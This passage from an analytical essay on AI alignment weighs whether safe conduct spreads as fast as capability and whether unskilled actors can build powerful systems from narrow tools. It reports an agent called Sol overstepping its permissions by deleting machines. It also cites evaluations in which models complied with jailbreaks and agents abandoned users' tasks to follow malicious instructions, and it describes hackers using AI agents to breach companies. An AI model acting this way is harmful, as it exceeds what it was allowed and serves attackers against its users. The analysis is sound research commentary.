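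A lost alignment method would have a better chance of being rediscovered today than in 2013, because several companies now employ people to work on closely related problems. In 2013 Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that there was a lot of incentive to solve the problem of how a machine could learn what to value, but when Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt knew of nobody. Yudkowsky wrongly expected that to be true in 30 years as well.

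But a follower doesn't have to rediscover a published goal-control method. It does have to use the method and work to make it effective. The calculation about secrecy assumed that everyone would do so immediately, and tests of followers' models cast doubt on that.

### Skill without the conduct

The method behind R1 rewards correct answers, so it works whatever else the developer wants from the model. A team that discovers it independently gets no guidance from OpenAI about when the model should refuse a request or check with the user, and has to supply that guidance separately.

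In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The capability gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The models differed much more in conduct. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to abandon the user's task and follow malicious instructions.

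These results fit the idea that skills spread faster than good conduct, but the percentages aren't on the same scale, and nobody has calculated how many months DeepSeek was behind in resisting manipulation. Independent tests would be useful because CAISI is an American agency whose job included assessing foreign rivals, and the commerce secretary presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, presentation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 94 and 8 per cent.

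The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. If this was deliberate, DeepSeek gave its models a goal, though not one OpenAI or the American government would have chosen. The difference might also come partly from the training data. Either way, it would be odd to count it as another failure to keep up, because a team can match the leader's methods and still produce a model that serves different ends.

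Evidence on newer models is more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks, but it appeared to resist manipulation better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The conduct of followers' models can improve too, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether it is catching up with that of the leaders' models.

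Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that a developer behind the leaders can build a model with a dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it performed on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and only four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

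The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results don't directly compare the models' conduct. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of good conduct. None of these evaluations tested whether a model stays within its permissions during an ordinary job, which is where Sol went wrong.

Copying a model may transfer its behavior better than independently rediscovering its methods does. A model trained on another model's answers could pick up its refusals and caution along with its skills, if the training data includes examples of them. A company that blocks such distillation to protect its lead might therefore also block one way for its model's good habits to spread. Those habits might not last, because later training can easily reverse them. Anyone can do that training on an open-weight model, and CAISI warns that people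 who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they were at release.

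## Whether unsophisticated actors could assemble a powerful system from narrow tools

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all employ people who could work on a model's goals if the company wanted them to, but someone who has never trained a model can't do that work. If such a person could make a powerful system by connecting existing programs, then building a powerful system would not require knowing how to control its goals. Careful companies would also achieve less by holding back models or keeping methods secret, because the parts would already be on sale.

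In this scenario, unskilled people combine *narrow tools*, programs or models that each do one kind of task, such as translating text or planning a route. A *scaffold*, made of ordinary software, passes work between the tools so that together they can carry out a long job. How plausible this scenario is depends on what "powerful" means. A system could be powerful because it does most kinds of intellectual work, or because it can do serious damage in one field. The second is much easier to achieve, and nearly all the evidence about unskilled people concerns it.

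### General ability from ordinary parts

When Brian Tomasik studied machine learning as a student, he was disappointed that it looked like a bag of tricks for handling data. Then he learned some cognitive science, and the parts of the brain looked just as dumb when he examined them closely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he concludes that narrow AI differs from a brain in degree rather than kind, so a lot of work on narrow AI could lead to broad AI if people combined the parts in the right ways.

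Tomasik's later essay *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* describes how this might happen. A computer has programs that do particular jobs, such as playing music, and others, such as the operating system, that coordinate them. An economy similarly has specialised industries, and governments and trade associations that monitor them. Tomasik expects people to keep automating both kinds of work, from driving trucks to supervising other automated systems, until the result deserves to be called AGI, but he doesn't expect a single moment when narrow systems become general.

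Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a similar case in terms of services. A service performs a task for whoever asks, as a translation program does. People can automate the tasks that make up AI research too, so the available services could eventually include developing new ones. A society with enough services could do almost any intellectual work at a superhuman level without anyone building a single generally intelligent agent. Drexler thinks the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine clearly focused competencies.

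In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call their version of such a system "patchwork AGI" and give the example of producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to look for trends, and a coordinating agent combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to favour such groups over paying for the most capable model when cheap specialists are good enough.

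These accounts all describe what a whole society might do. Tomasik expects many sectors to change together in response to small advances, and patchwork AGI would be "a mature, decentralised economy of agents". These accounts support the claim that general ability can come from parts, as does Muehlhauser's 2013 guess that a patchwork would be the fastest route to AGI. They give much less support to the idea that one person could assemble such a system.

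Tomašev and colleagues describe one way a small actor might assemble a powerful system from narrow tools. A loose network of agents could suddenly turn into a patchwork AGI if somebody introduced a better *orchestrator*, the program that divides up a job and chooses a tool for each piece. That person wouldn't have to understand the tools, and might not realise what they had done, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.

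But an orchestrator that can break down any job, pick the right tool and judge the result has to know a great deal about the world, so most of the system's generality would be in the orchestrator. The other agents in the DeepMind paper aren't very narrow either. Many consist of a general language model plus software that specialises it, and Tomašev and colleagues note that they may all be copies of one model. A group like that shows that general models can divide up work, which is less surprising than general ability emerging from a route planner and a translation program.

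### Hundreds of skills and a lot of computing

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubts that a small project could get very far ahead by finding a clever way to put a system together. He never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, success with most big systems depends on "getting lots of detail right". According to a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, a project that wanted to be much better at learning would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

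Anders Sandberg makes a related argument about people. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so experts specialise. A project that needs many kinds of expertise therefore needs many experts, which sets a minimum size for the group. A small group can hire the experts it lacks, but then it is no longer small.

Tomasik gives a calculation that shows why one brilliant part doesn't help much. Imagine an economy with 100 equally important components. In one year, one of them grows by 10,000 per cent and the others grow by 2 per cent. The size of the economy is then multiplied by

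0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2

One component is 101 times as big as before, but the total has only doubled. If a job needed all 100 components, as a long job might, the improvement could make no difference, because the other 99 would still limit performance on the job.

Someone also has to connect the tools. If 30 tools use different formats and each has to work with every other, a programmer has to write 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 connections. If they share a format, the programmer writes only one per tool. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, could matter as much as better agents. Assembly takes less skill with such a standard, because the assembler no longer has to know how each tool works inside. But the standard doesn't supply missing tools or help anyone notice that the route planner has received yesterday's map.

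Hanson and Sandberg were arguing about whether a small group could get far ahead of everybody else, which is much harder than what an unskilled person needs to do. Somebody who wants to break into a company's website, for example, only needs a system that is better than the company's defences. Sandberg says a small group must hire the experts it lacks, but anyone can now spend a few dollars to rent a general model that has some skill in hundreds of fields instead. The group can stay small because a large company has already built the model.

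Computing power is a similar obstacle. Tomasik came to expect gradual progress partly because a friend pointed out how much computing power a human-level mind would need. Even a perfect algorithm would need either enormous hardware or a lot of approximations. Goertzel, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks coping with limited resources is a critical part of intelligence, and that AGI would be trivial without those limits. But whoever trains the model bears most of the computing cost, while a customer pays only for the answers, so a novice who couldn't afford to build a general model could still use one.

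### Twenty steps in a row

A system that passes work from tool to tool also has to get each step right. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job, then a job with n steps succeeds with probability

pⁿ

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of job it completes half the time |
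|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | less than 0.01% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

If each step in a chain of 20 works 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The last column shows that small improvements make a large difference when tools are already reliable. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lets the system manage jobs about ten times as long.

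This probably explains much of what happened to the first popular agent scaffolds. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists released programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which prompted a language model to break a goal into tasks, do one of them, and use the result to decide what to do next. Anyone who could install these programs could run them, and some people took them for an early form of AGI. But the agents tended to lose track of the job or repeat themselves. Later scaffolds have better ways of storing notes and calling tools, but many use much the same loop. The biggest change is that the models inside them make fewer mistakes at each step.

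Newer models are also better at noticing their mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose an agent notices a fraction c of its failures and gets one more attempt at each of those steps. Its success rate per step is then

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 95 per cent and c is 80 per cent, this comes to 98.8 per cent. The chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 79 per cent, even though the agent is no more likely to get any step right the first time.

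A scaffold can easily retry a failed step, but something has to detect the failure first. When a program has to pass a set of tests, a few lines of code can check it. Most work has no such test. If a translation tool turns 3 April into 4 March, the booking tool will reserve a room for 4 March and report no error, because it has done its own task correctly. Someone who knew what the trip was for would notice the mistake, but neither tool has that information. A chain of narrow tools is therefore likely to have a low c for most kinds of work, and a skilled engineer would have to raise it by writing a separate check for each kind of mistake. With a general model in the loop, an unskilled user gets many of these checks without having to think of them.

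The formula also matters less to people who can tolerate many failures. A company has only one set of accounts to prepare, so a system that succeeds 10 per cent of the time is useless to it. A criminal can run an equally unreliable system on a thousand websites and ignore the roughly 900 failures.

### Where an assembled system's goals sit

Suppose a shopkeeper writes code, called a scaffold, to connect a program that forecasts demand, a database of suppliers and a program that writes orders. The scaffold sorts the suppliers by price and orders from the cheapest. The system favors cheap suppliers because of the line of code that sorts them, not because of the forecaster, which was trained to predict demand accurately. If the cheapest supplier never delivers, the shopkeeper or a hired programmer can find that line and change it.

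Like the chess program with its scoring routine, this system has an identifiable part that specifies its goal, so its goals and capabilities are separable in design. Building from narrow tools therefore has an advantage for goal control.

The advantage gets smaller as the number of parts grows. An agent that bargains with suppliers and an agent that schedules deliveries may have different measures of success, and the system's behaviour will come from both. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group, such as a corporation, can have aims that differ from its members' aims, and that tests of each agent may not predict the group's harmful behaviour. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the result when many people have contributed parts. Tomasik expects that, at least in the short run, nobody will have written down an overall utility function for such a system. Drexler also argues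 that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. He counts this in favour of AI services, since a system that isn't one big agent is less likely to act like a dangerous one. But it also means that nobody can find out what the system will do by examining just one part.

A general model at the centre also changes the situation because it behaves in ways it learned in training. An operator might type a one-line instruction and run it through a scaffold that somebody else wrote. If something comes up that neither covers, as when Sol couldn't find the machines it had permission to delete, what happens next depends largely on the model. The operator has chosen the goal, but the company that trained the model has had more influence over how the system pursues it.

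An unskilled person who assembles a system from narrow tools has to express the goal in code. With a general model, a plain sentence will often do, because developers have trained their models to follow requests, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The user therefore gets a good deal of goal control along with the capability. That control is limited, since a model that does what a careless person asks may do a lot of damage that the person never thought to forbid. People can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so the limits its developer chose may not survive in somebody else's system.

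### Do tools stay tools?

Drexler thinks people can keep setting the important goals while AI services help achieve them. Developers would create new services "guided by concrete human goals", with the help of models that predict what people would approve of. He argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and that effective human oversight adds value rather than getting in the way. A society with superhuman services also has less use for an agent that can rewrite itself.

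In a short post called *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong had already described one way this might fail. Suppose you ask a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the resources you have. The best plans use those resources efficiently, and the tool itself is one of the most useful. So for almost any goal, a very good plan would be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal directly. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that happens to copy the tool's software into an agent, or one that has you constantly consulting the tool and always following its advice.

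One reader objected that a tool does what you ask and then stops. If you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, you don't get a route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. That is true only of a tool that searches through plans of every kind, including plans about itself. A translation program doesn't do that, however good it gets. Armstrong admitted that he could make the argument work in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised.

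Another reader worried that people would turn tools into agents themselves through a series of small additions, each of which seemed sensible at the time. This looks like the better prediction. Hobbyists and companies turned chatbots into agents because people wanted tasks done, not just advice on how to do them. They let the models run code, then browse the web, then continue without asking permission, and they didn't need a plan from a chatbot to do it. Drexler himself warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop and could empower bad actors.

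Karnofsky had a similar tool in mind in the 2013 discussion at MIRI. He had suggested that AI might develop like Google Maps, which shows you a plan and leaves you to carry it out. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't be very safe if people followed the plans without really understanding them, and he was sure they would. Steinhardt joked that he never followed Google Maps without understanding it because "its suggestions are so bad". People do check a tool that is often wrong, but they tend to stop checking once it is nearly always right. By then, the person who formally makes each decision may have little influence over it.

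In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky also said that an AI that only answers questions and has no goals at any level might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to build than a friendly one. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and didn't see how an AI without goals could help to design anything. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that programmers already got help from software such as compilers and proof assistants. Current AI partly supports both sides. Models that mostly answered questions did help programmers a great deal, but companies then made them into agents because that was even more helpful.

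Yudkowsky thought a paperclip maximiser might start as "a big soup of heuristics" and later transform itself into an agent with something like a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei both disagreed. If Yudkowsky was right, a carelessly assembled patchwork could end up with a single goal that none of its builders chose. There is still no clear example of this, and in the cases where people have used agents to do harm, people chose the goals.

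### What people with little skill have managed

In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice had used commercial AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to breach 14 companies. The agents did the laborious work, but the hacker was still inexperienced and left some serious gaps in his own work.

A larger case followed in the autumn. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of computing, or $50 for each success. Each attempt cost around $4, so the hacker could afford to fail at most of them.

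It isn't clear how much harm these breaches did. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker had taken, and one of the companies, SharkNinja, said the site in question held only product support information. It also isn't clear how skilled the hacker was. The instructions to the agents were very short, but they mentioned preferred tactics, which suggests that the hacker knew something about hacking. Fagerland said some of what the agents did was "not script kiddie stuff" (a script kiddie is someone who runs other people's hacking programs without understanding them). That remark was about the agents, so the hacker may still have been a script kiddie.

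Another campaign shows the risk of inferring from brief instructions that attackers are novices. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that in August and September 2026, attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and broke into or took data from 10 of them. They often gave the agents little more than a target and a one-line goal. But researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks think, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence in China's interest. Someone had also gathered information about at least one target beforehand. The attackers were probably one operator or a small team, but not beginners.

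The same researchers concluded that AI had increased the number and breadth of attacks, but not their complexity. Fagerland's account gives a somewhat different impression. Both could be accurate, because an agent that tries many familiar approaches for hours may occasionally combine them in a way that surprises an expert. The most obvious effect was on scale. Working hours used to limit how many targets an attacker could pursue at a time, but in this case one person or a few pursued 19 within two weeks.

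None of these reports has a comparison group, so nobody knows how many companies the novice would have breached without AI, or how many other novices tried the same thing and failed. Fagerland found the attackers he studied because they had accidentally left their control software visible on the internet. Careless attackers are therefore easier to study than careful ones, and successful attacks are more likely to make the news than failed ones.

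In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks with or without help from AI. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The groups were about equal in size, so that means four people against five. The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but it can't rule out a useful amount of help, because a trial of this size would usually miss a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The models dated from the middle of 2025, so later ones might do better.

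The difference between the two fields isn't very surprising. An agent can attack a website directly, see at once whether it worked, and try again at almost no cost. In a laboratory, the novice has to do the work by hand, the model can't detect or correct every mistake, and a failed step is expensive to repeat. In terms of the reliability formula, the model may have improved the advice at each step while the success rate still depended on the person's manual skill. Evidence that beginners can do damage with AI in computing therefore doesn't show that they can do it in fields where someone has to handle physical materials.

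### A general model that someone else built

None of these people assembled a powerful system from narrow tools. The attackers in the three hacking cases used general models that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or Z.ai had trained at great expense. The two autumn campaigns also used the same scaffold, which its author had made freely available. The attackers in the Palo Alto Networks case had customised their copy, but when some targets resisted, they seem to have kept the scaffold and switched to a stronger model. They evidently thought the model was limiting them.

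We can tell the two kinds of assembly apart by imagining each without a general model. The shopkeeper's ordering system would work as before, because it never had one. The hackers would be left with a loop that passed messages to nothing and ordinary security tools that experts have used for years, which did not on their own let novices break into a hundred companies for $5,000.

The evidence supports the claim that people with little skill can do serious things with a general model and a scaffold, at least in computing, but not that they can produce general ability from narrow tools. Anyone who tries still faces the obstacles that Hanson and Sandberg described. Tomasik and Drexler may yet be right that a whole society could reach AGI by accumulating tools and services, but that would take a huge number of skilled people, even if none of them understood the result.

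Far fewer companies can train a strong general model than people can run a scaffold. Unskilled actors depend on what those companies sell or give away, which makes the situation easier to manage in one respect. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off an account. Companies can't do this with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and such models trail the best closed ones by only months.

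Drexler's idea of a service that develops services could also make the distinction less useful. A beginner can now ask a general model to find the tools, write the scaffold and repair it when it breaks. The expertise would then come from the model, even though it would look from the outside as if the beginner had assembled a powerful system from parts. Most of the system's behaviour in the many situations the beginner hadn't thought about would also come from the model.
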